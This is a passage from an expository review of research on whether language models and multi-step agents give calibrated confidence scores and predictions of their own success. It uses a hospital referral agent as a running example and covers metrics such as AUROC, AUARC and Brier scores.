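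In the example of the 200 recommendations, the last real cut-off rejects 80 answers and leaves 120, of which 75% are right. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 100% when every answer has been rejected. Linear interpolation therefore draws a line from 75% up to 100%, even though the 120 remaining answers all have the same score and no cut-off can separate them. The area is 0.82 with linear interpolation and 0.74 with stepwise interpolation, and almost all of the difference comes from that line. A constant score, which has no cut-offs, would get 0.86 with linear interpolation, which is higher than the result for the agent's actual scores. With stepwise interpolation, it would get 0.725, the overall accuracy.

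Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore recommend stepwise interpolation. They found that several published evaluations used linear interpolation, probably because it is the default in a common software function. Readers comparing AUARC figures for clustered scores should check which method produced them.

They also propose a way to break the ties. As Grossman and Chen did with one-digit scores, they average the possible digits in each place, weighted by their token probabilities. The score becomes

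Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit is *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit is *d*),

where *d* runs from 0 to 9. If the model gave the tens digit a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the units digit 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0, the score would be 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. Another answer on which the model also wrote "95", but with less hesitation, would get a higher score.

This increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 per task to at least 630, at no extra cost. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user would have to reject 28% of the answers instead of 40%. The stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the best other method.

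Ranking improved less, with the AUROC rising only from 0.661 to 0.670, below the 0.689 the model achieved when it rated its two most likely labels. The ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234), so the scores were as overconfident as before. The new scores correlated closely with the old ones (0.89 on average). The method mainly gives users a finer choice of cut-offs.

The formula also requires access to token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models, and a tokenizer that treats each digit separately. It has no hundreds digit, so it can't represent a score of 100. It also treats the two digits as independent, although the model chooses the units digit after it has written the tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this as an approximation because the tens digit has much more influence on the result.

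### A check that needs no results

Every test described so far requires known diagnoses, which a hospital may not have for months. In the meantime, an evaluator can check whether the agent's probabilities are consistent. She asks the agent for the probability that a patient has the condition and, in a fresh context, for the probability that the patient doesn't have it. The two numbers should add up to 1. She uses a fresh context because a model that gives both numbers in one reply can easily make them add up.

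Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, applied this check to seven models from 2024. They paired each claim with its negation, using claims of uncertain truth such as one about a small average difference in IQ between left-handed and right-handed people. They asked for each probability five times and averaged the answers. The table gives the share of pairs for which the sum of the two averages differed from 100% by more than 5, 10 and 15 percentage points.

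| Model | More than 5 points | More than 10 points | More than 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 53% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Average of seven models | 86% | 72% | 64% |

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference on average. The GPT-4o figures come from only 100 pairs, but the failures are too common to be due to the small sample.

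A newer model did better but still failed at times. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 texts, each of which had one of three possible labels, and asked Qwen3.8-27B whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities it stated for each text and label should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.122 on average. Only 12% of the 480 pairs were off by more than 0.1, but those were often off by a lot. In 47 pairs, the model gave both the statement and its negation a probability above 0.5.

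The model used only eight values, and 70% of its answers were 0.95 or 0.05, which helps to explain this pattern. Its answers to the two questions summed to exactly 1 when one was 0.95 and the other 0.05, but to 1.9 when both were 0.95. When Li and colleagues used the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no" instead of the stated numbers, the average miss was larger, at 0.293, and the sums tended to be too low.

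A failed check puts a lower limit on the error in the probabilities. If the agent gives 80% for illness and 50% for no illness, the sum is 30 points too high. Whatever the patient's real chance of illness, the two errors must add up to at least 30 points, so at least one of the numbers is wrong by 15 points or more. Some of the error may be random variation between runs. Asking each question twice in the same words shows how much the answers vary.

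The test should include cases where the agent is uncertain. When it is nearly certain, its probabilities for yes and no will almost always add up to about 1, as 1% and 98% do. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a related rule about how conditional probabilities combine into an overall one, and it leaves out questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90% for this reason.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the check only compares the agent's numbers with each other. An agent that always wrote 50% would pass every time, and so would one that gave every healthy patient a 95% chance of being ill and a 5% chance of not being ill.

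## Do stated confidence scores track accuracy on single questions?

A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so researchers also check stated confidence against known answers. Most use exam or trivia questions, which have one correct answer and are easy to mark. Across experiments, the scores ranged from no better than chance to almost perfect at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

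### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that language models can often judge their own answers. It used two scores computed from the model rather than written by it: P(True), a token probability, and P(IK), short for "I know", which a probe predicts from the question before the model answers.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell, Zhou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number. In models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. But in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu, Lu and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high, though less so in more capable models, and that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide to accuracy.

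These findings are compatible, because a score can be better calibrated than the alternative and still be far too high. But Kim and Kang point out that studies comparing stated confidence with token probabilities have reached different conclusions about which is better. Researchers have since tested newer models and examined how much of this disagreement comes from the method of measuring confidence.

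### Scores that stay high when accuracy falls

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from small models answering hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The models had to give the letter of their answer without reasoning first. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

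| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.78 | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.63 | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.67 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.71 | 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.61 | 90% |

The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the scores were too high throughout. The averages of 85% to 98% are typical for stated confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy is so large because the models were only somewhat more accurate than random guessing, which would score 10%.

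The same models did much better on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where Qwen-2.5-7B was right about 90% of the time. A stated confidence of 93% on every question would be 67 points too high on MMLU-Pro but only 3 points too high on ARC-Challenge. On the four easier sets of questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no consistent difference in calibration error between stated confidence and token probabilities.

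Some prompts produced no usable number. With one rewording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score for only 0.2% of film reviews. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this failure.

Larger models' stated confidence is also insensitive to difficulty. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, to recommend ten items to each customer from a catalogue and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models didn't have access to the catalogue, so they sometimes recommended items that weren't in it. The share of recommendations that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99% across the models and three catalogues, but average confidence only from 67 to 86.

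Each model's confidence stayed roughly constant, at about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral Large. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films, where at least 97% of their recommendations existed, and overconfident about toys, where at most 51% did. Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how good a recommendation was rather than how likely the item was to be in the catalogue. If so, part of the mismatch comes from asking for "confidence" without specifying what it meant.

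Calibration error can also differ between datasets even when stated confidence separates right from wrong answers about equally well. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten ways of measuring confidence in 11 models. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.66 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame. The calibration error was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agent whose confidence is 15 points too high on one kind of case will be 15 points too high on another.

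### A ranking of 15 models

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues with 200 four-choice questions, allows a comparison between newer commercial models. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Model or baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
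| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Flash-Lite did worst by a wide margin, with the same score as a model that claimed certainty on every question and was wrong 37% of the time. Within each generation, the larger model did better, with Claude Opus beating Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro beating Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning also helped GPT-5 up to a point, but the 0.004 difference between standard and high effort is too small to interpret with 200 questions.

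Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, spread its scores over the whole range, and its answers were right more often at higher scores. It was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Flash-Lite, the worst model, gave almost all its answers scores either near 25%, the level for a pure guess, or between 80% and 100%. It was severely overconfident on questions that required it to imagine a physical scene or recall a particular word from a book, and it also did poorly on mathematics.

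The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on how good the confidence scores are, so a model can rank highly partly because it makes few mistakes. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always reporting 70.5% confidence. The volunteer's actual confidence scores cut that by half, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cut its equivalent score by only 28%, from 0.143 to 0.103. By this measure, the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the two Brier scores are almost equal. (The volunteer's accuracies on the four types of question average 66%, not 70.5%, but either figure leads to the same conclusion.) The volunteer was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so this isn't a general comparison between people and models.

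Refusals also affected the ranking. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. This scoring would help a model that was otherwise going to be confidently wrong and hurt one that knew the word.

### Scientific questions

Müller and colleagues found no relation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models and a slight one in some reasoning models, most clearly in gpt-oss on the hardest questions. Their questions required long answers. For the multiple-choice sets, they showed the model one option at a time and had it reason about whether that option was correct. This turned each four-choice question into four yes-or-no judgements, which makes the result relevant to recommendations.

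Their summary measure may understate how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They grouped the answers by confidence and correlated each group's confidence with its accuracy, giving every group equal weight. If a model gives 95% of its answers a score of 90 or more, the other 5% are spread over most of the groups. The correlation then depends largely on the accuracies of those small groups, which vary a lot by chance. An AUROC avoids this problem because it gives equal weight to each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

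Among the four methods that Müller and colleagues compared, only agreement between sampled answers was well calibrated.

### Near-perfect ranking on trivia

The best result for stated confidence comes from a small test of 100 trivia questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. The models wrote an answer and a confidence score in one response, with no examples or extra training. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and the calibration errors were below 0.05.

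These figures depend on very few mistakes. With one disputed question excluded, DeepSeek had 9 wrong answers and Sonnet had 8, so a single confident mistake could lower the AUROC by up to 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.125 for Sonnet. Meyer and colleagues call their intervals descriptive for this reason.

Marking errors also had a large effect, because a model looks overconfident when its confident correct answers are marked wrong. An automatic comparison with the reference answers initially found 14 mistakes by DeepSeek and 12 by Sonnet. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that about a third were correct answers or concerned the disputed question. For example, one reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight.

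The check covered only answers the program had marked wrong. Any wrong answers the program had accepted would still have been counted as right, so the corrected accuracies of 91% and 92% may be slightly too high.

Some of the remaining high-confidence mistakes recurred when Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times. DeepSeek repeated the mistake all three times for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

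### Yes-or-no tasks

Studies of yes-or-no tasks give less encouraging results. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on X-ray images of 1,000 children's wrists, half of them fractured. For each image, the models answered whether there was a fracture and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

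| Model | Accuracy per patient | AUROC for fracture, per image | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 0.493 | 56.1 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 0.488 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.6% | 0.518 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Gemini gave a confidence score of 90 for 99.4% of the images. The models could hardly detect fractures, so their uninformative confidence scores aren't surprising. A conventional image classifier that the researchers had trained on similar X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.905, which shows that the images contained enough information to detect fractures. Newer language models may read them better.

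Haupt and colleagues appear to have misread GPT-4o's scores when they computed the AUROC. They treated each score as confidence in the answer and converted it into a chance of fracture. But GPT-4o mostly gave high scores with "yes" and low scores with "no", as though the score were already the chance of fracture. The conversion turns a "no" with a score of 10 into a 90% chance of fracture, when the score apparently represented a 10% chance. The AUROC would probably have been poor even with the correct reading, because GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time.

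The same habit can explain why GPT-4o's average confidence was higher when it was wrong. Only 44% of the individual images showed a fracture, so a model answering at random would be right more often with "no" than with "yes". If it also wrote low numbers with "no", its average confidence would be lower when it was right.

Screening papers for a literature review is another yes-or-no task, in which reviewers read thousands of abstracts to decide which papers to consider. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had models from four developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, decide whether to include each abstract and give a confidence from 0 to 1. They compared these decisions with those of human reviewers in two psychiatric reviews. When one model worked alone, overall accuracy was high but calibration was consistently weak.

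High accuracy means little here because only 71 of the 7,741 abstracts in the larger review belonged to papers that the reviewers finally included, so excluding everything would be 99% accurate. A weakly calibrated model could also be underconfident rather than overconfident, for example if it is right 99% of the time but states a confidence of 0.9. Reviewers need to know whether wrongly excluded papers have lower confidence scores than rightly excluded ones, which neither accuracy nor calibration error measures. Calibration error fell markedly when a second model reviewed the first model's decision and confidence, but sensitivity improved only modestly.

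The AUROC of stated confidence can even fall far below chance. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, a 2026 study of whether models can tell if one variable directly causes another, tested a small Qwen3 model with five prompts. On three of the study's datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.13 to 0.66. Asking the model to reason first raised the AUROC on all three, for example from 0.27 to 0.55 on a dataset about COVID-19.

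A score with an AUROC of 0.13 is informative but ranks pairs in the wrong order, since reversing the ranking would give 0.87. One possible explanation is that the model stated its confidence in its answer, but the score was treated as the probability of a causal link. Most pairs of variables have no direct link, so a model that is very confident in its correct "no" answers would give its highest scores to pairs without one.

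The referral agent gave each of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 95% or 60%. Ranking patients by the converted probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.92. Ranking them by the stated confidence instead would give 0.42, because 700 of the healthy patients had a "no" at 95% and would be placed in the top group.

### Why the AUROC differs between studies

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used about 2,500 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested three newer models on ultrasound cases. The table compares how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones in these two medical studies and on general questions.

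| Questions | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | Phi-3-Mini (lowest) to GPT-4o (highest) | 0.51–0.70 |
| Ultrasound cases | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 | 0.53, 0.71, 0.72 |
| SciQ and PopQA (Xia and colleagues) | Average of 11 models | 0.64, 0.66 |
| Four sets of factual questions (Kim and Kang) | Average of five open models | 0.70 |
| Trivia (Meyer and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek Flash | 0.94, 0.96 |

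Dai and Wang reported 0.74 to 0.88, and Kumaran found 0.51 to 0.68. Differences between the models explain part of this spread. On the same medical exam questions, Phi-3-Mini was at chance and GPT-4o was clearly above it. But several differences in method can change the figure just as much.

The pooling error, in which a score gets credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, can also arise within a single set of questions. Xia and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which each question had its own chance *p* of a right answer, with *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and the confidence score was *p*. The score did not depend on which answer the model had given, yet its AUROC was 0.83.

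The exact value follows from a short calculation. Among right answers, questions with a high *p* are more common, with a density of 2*p*. Among wrong answers, the share with a value below *p* is 2*p* − *p*². The chance that a right answer has the higher score is therefore

∫ 2*p* (2*p* − *p*²) d*p* = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If every question had the same difficulty, the same method would give 0.5.

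Models' stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the question. Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, in separate prompts, and asked for the probability that each was correct. The models gave the correct answer higher confidence in 32% of the pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Counting ties as half, that is an AUROC of 0.55 within questions, compared with 0.70 for the models' own answers across questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the models hadn't produced the supplied answers, but it suggests that much of the 0.70 reflects how hard the question looks.

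Xia and colleagues found a similar result with answers sampled from the models themselves. On SciQ, the gap in stated confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) between answers with different meanings was only about 0.03 larger than the gap between equivalent answers. On PopQA, it was 0.07 larger.

Meyer and colleagues compared confidence written with the answer and confidence requested afterwards, in a separate prompt that asked whether the answer was true. Asking afterwards lowered DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.920 and raised Sonnet's from 0.937 to 0.959. The models made so few errors that neither change is firm evidence that either timing is better. Asking afterwards had a larger effect on DeepSeek's calibration, lowering its average confidence to 78% although 91% of its answers were right.

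They then kept the answers fixed and reworded the later question. In one version they asked for a probability from 0 to 100, and in another for the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a hospital sent every case with a score below 80% to a doctor, rewording the question would change which patients a doctor reviewed.

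Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02 across ten wordings of the prompt when the answer stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the result from Meyer and colleagues, but the two studies reworded different parts of the prompt. Xia and colleagues changed the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Meyer and colleagues changed the request for confidence, which could be expected to matter more. A score that is almost constant will also look robust under any rewording.

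The wording of an answer also affects stated confidence. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, Kim and Kang found that models gave 0.11 more confidence to the standard form of a correct answer than to the first alternative listed. The models usually used the standard form themselves, so they may have been rating familiar wording as well as correctness.

In the medical exam study, token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87, higher than stated confidence for every model. For free-text answers, which measure does better can depend on the prompt used to read the token probabilities. Kim and Kang found that the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.13 higher than that of token probabilities read after the question alone, but 0.06 lower than that of token probabilities read after the prompt that had produced the answer. The model's answers and stated confidence were the same in both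 comparisons.

Changing the prompt changed which score was better in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 8 of those the difference was statistically clear both before and after the change. Similar differences between experiments could explain some of the disagreement in earlier research. When models instead chose a letter from a list of options, changing the prompt shifted the difference between the scores by only 0.04 on average and never changed which was better, so the medical exam result is probably less sensitive to the prompt.

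A reported AUROC may not be based on stated confidence. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90 for "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing a number. These probabilities were also more reliable in some models than in others. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 1.7% were wrong for one model and 12.8% for another.

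Small samples alone can produce large differences between models. In the ultrasound study, the 95% interval for the score of Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was 0.44 to 0.63, and GPT-5's was 0.61 to 0.83. Averaging the stated confidence over repeated runs put all three models between 0.64 and 0.66, with Gemini slightly ahead.

### Which findings carry over to a new task

The most consistent finding is that average stated confidence changes too little with task difficulty. This holds for small open models and large commercial ones, on exam questions and in recommendations. As a result, whether models are overconfident or underconfident depends on the task. When Kim and Kang required answers to match the reference exactly, stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15 of the combinations they examined, whereas Ravikumar's models were underconfident whenever they recommended films. Language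 models are therefore likely to be overconfident on hard questions, but they aren't overconfident on every task.

Ranking is usually better than chance in capable models, but by an uncertain margin. Most averages are between 0.6 and 0.75, and the figures above 0.9 are based on 17 wrong answers in total. Larger models tend to do better, but not reliably enough for a hospital to skip its own test. Xia and colleagues found only weak improvements with size across their confidence measures, and the worst model on ConfidenceBench was one of its developer's newest.

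Whether one kind of confidence score is better than another, or whether 80% is a safe threshold, depends most on the protocol. A hospital that uses a threshold should set it with the same prompt, request for confidence and kind of patients that the agent will have in practice. If any of these changes, the hospital should measure the errors above and below the threshold again.

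## Are agents that work through many steps better judges of their own success?

In recent experiments, agents were usually overconfident about whole tasks, and seeing more of the work did not reliably help them tell successes from failures. An agent that has opened the patient's file, fetched the blood results and looked up a guideline has more information than a model answering a single question, which might make its confidence more accurate. But it can also make a mistake at any step, and its final confidence score has to account for that risk across all of them.

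### One score for many steps

Lin and colleagues sort an agent's uncertainty into five sources. Two are standard in statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the task, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The other three arise because agents use tools, build on their own earlier steps and exchange messages with other agents. Each source needs a different response, shown here for the referral agent.

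| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | The request doesn't say which test the doctor has in mind | Ask the doctor |
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know the current guideline | Look it up or defer |
| Tools and environment | The database returns last year's blood results | Check another source |
| Accumulated error | A misread age at the first step distorts every later one | Go back and redo the work |
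| Other agents | A second agent with similar training repeats the mistake and seems to confirm it | Keep dissenting views and weigh the claims |

A score of 70% could reflect any of these, so it doesn't tell the doctor what to do about the remaining 30%.

The confidence score for a run can't be computed from the scores for its steps. If every step must succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance of success, a run of 4 steps succeeds 81% of the time and a run of 20 steps only 36%. But an agent's steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The true chance that the run succeeds is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

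For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their results, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two steps each succeed 95% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 92.6%, compared with 90.3% if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations between steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate for runs of more than a few steps. Multiplication also assumes that an agent can't recover from a failed step, although many agents retry. The chance of success therefore has to be estimated for the whole run and compared with how runs turned out.

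A model also receives its own earlier reasoning as input at every step. If the referral agent wrote at step two that the patient had no family history of the illness, at step six it may treat that claim as a fact from the file. This could make an agent more confident as it goes along, whether or not the work is going well.

### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates at several points in the same task. They used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must change existing software, typically across several files, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. Three frontier models of the time attempted the tasks. Separate copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success from different information:

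- Before the work, the copy received the task description and could read the existing code, but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it received the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change, known as a patch, and estimated the chance that it was correct.
- In a variant of the review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

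The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC for separating successes from failures in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 75% of the run | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Review of the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
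| Review looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini had the largest gap in the ordinary reviews, predicting 77% success for patches that worked 22% of the time. Its estimates before starting the work were even further off. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

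Always predicting a model's own success rate would have done better than any of the reviews or advance estimates. This constant estimate gives a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores, before or after the work, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the patch, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it might not know the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

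The evidence for this pattern is weak. The differences in AUROC were 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09, and Kaddour and colleagues note that none is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. They consider the agreement between the three models suggestive, but if there were no real difference, the earlier estimate would still do better in all of three independent comparisons one time in eight. These comparisons also weren't independent, because all three models worked on the same tasks.

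Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs (by 46 points, compared with 38). The fall brought the estimates closer to the true success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error at 75% of the run (0.19) was lower than in the bug-finding review (0.30), which Kaddour and colleagues describe as the best calibrated method. But the lower estimates were almost no help in predicting which runs would fail, with AUROCs of 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.52 for Claude.

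Claude's average estimate rose from 17% three quarters of the way through the run to 61% for the finished patch. The last quarter of the work is unlikely to justify such a large increase. The prompts also differed, since the one used during the run asked about signs of confusion and the ordinary review asked whether the patch was correct.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with the ordinary review. In one task, an agent wrote a patch that failed; it added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results and gave it 25%.

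When most patches fail, lower average confidence is an improvement even if the reviewer finds no real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop in confidence for working and failed patches, to see whether the prompt did more than lower the average.

| Drop in the estimate | Working patches | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
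| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally. Recalibrating the ordinary estimates against known results worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. The prompt seems to have helped Gemini and Claude recognise bad patches, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

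Having another developer's model review the work doesn't clearly fix overconfidence. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. The reviewer was overconfident in every pairing, so bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the problem. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

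### Can experience correct the estimates?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chances on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The researchers switched off reasoning so that a model couldn't work out a solution before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

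The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it saw the results of all its earlier contracts. Every model could solve half the tasks and none could solve the rest, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

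Some models became more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and earned roughly nothing. Most models, including those whose profits rose most, got only slightly better at ranking tasks. Declining contracts at random would not have raised profits, so these models must have started using the ranking ability they already had better. No model fully corrected its estimates, and average predicted success stayed above 50% even after repeated failures.

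The models got a good deal of help from the prompt, which included an instruction to decline any contract they weren't confident about and a statement that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. The choice of tasks probably made ranking easier too, since it should be easier to distinguish a task that every model solves from one that no model solves than to distinguish two ordinary tasks.

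### A consistent choice can still be a bad one

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions matched their stated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cut-off in these estimates that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions, so the models behaved roughly as their estimates implied. The models tended to demand better odds than a pure profit-maximiser would.

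This check is somewhat lenient. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions they then used to measure the fit, and a model that accepts nearly everything will match a low cut-off almost automatically. The model also wrote its estimate just before its decision, in the same reply, which could have made the two agree.

Even perfect consistency wouldn't have made the decisions good. If *p* is the chance of success, a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so accepting is worthwhile above 50%. Suppose an agent faced such contracts with the estimates and success rates from the ordinary patch reviews:

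| | Estimate | Expected profit | Actual success rate | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | $0.46 | 35% | −$0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | $0.54 | 22% | −$0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | $0.22 | 27% | −$0.46 |

Accepting is the rational choice given each estimate, but it loses money in all three cases. Being more cautious would help only if it were enough to offset the error in the estimate. An agent that required a 70% chance of success would decline at Claude's estimate but still accept at the other two.

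The same can happen with a referral. If the threshold for referral is a 10% chance of illness, an agent that estimates 15% for patients whose real chance is 5% will follow the rule correctly and still refer people who shouldn't be referred.

### Confidence after every step

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. This time the agent doing the work gave the estimates. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with reasoning did no better than models without it.

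The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them, then became worse at it than when they started. They quickly became confident about the tasks they would solve, but their confidence in the others gradually rose to a similar level. This is consistent with an agent treating its own accumulating work as evidence of success, though the experiment didn't isolate that cause. Several Sonnet models regained their ability to rank tasks when prompted to reflect on the finished answer. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step.

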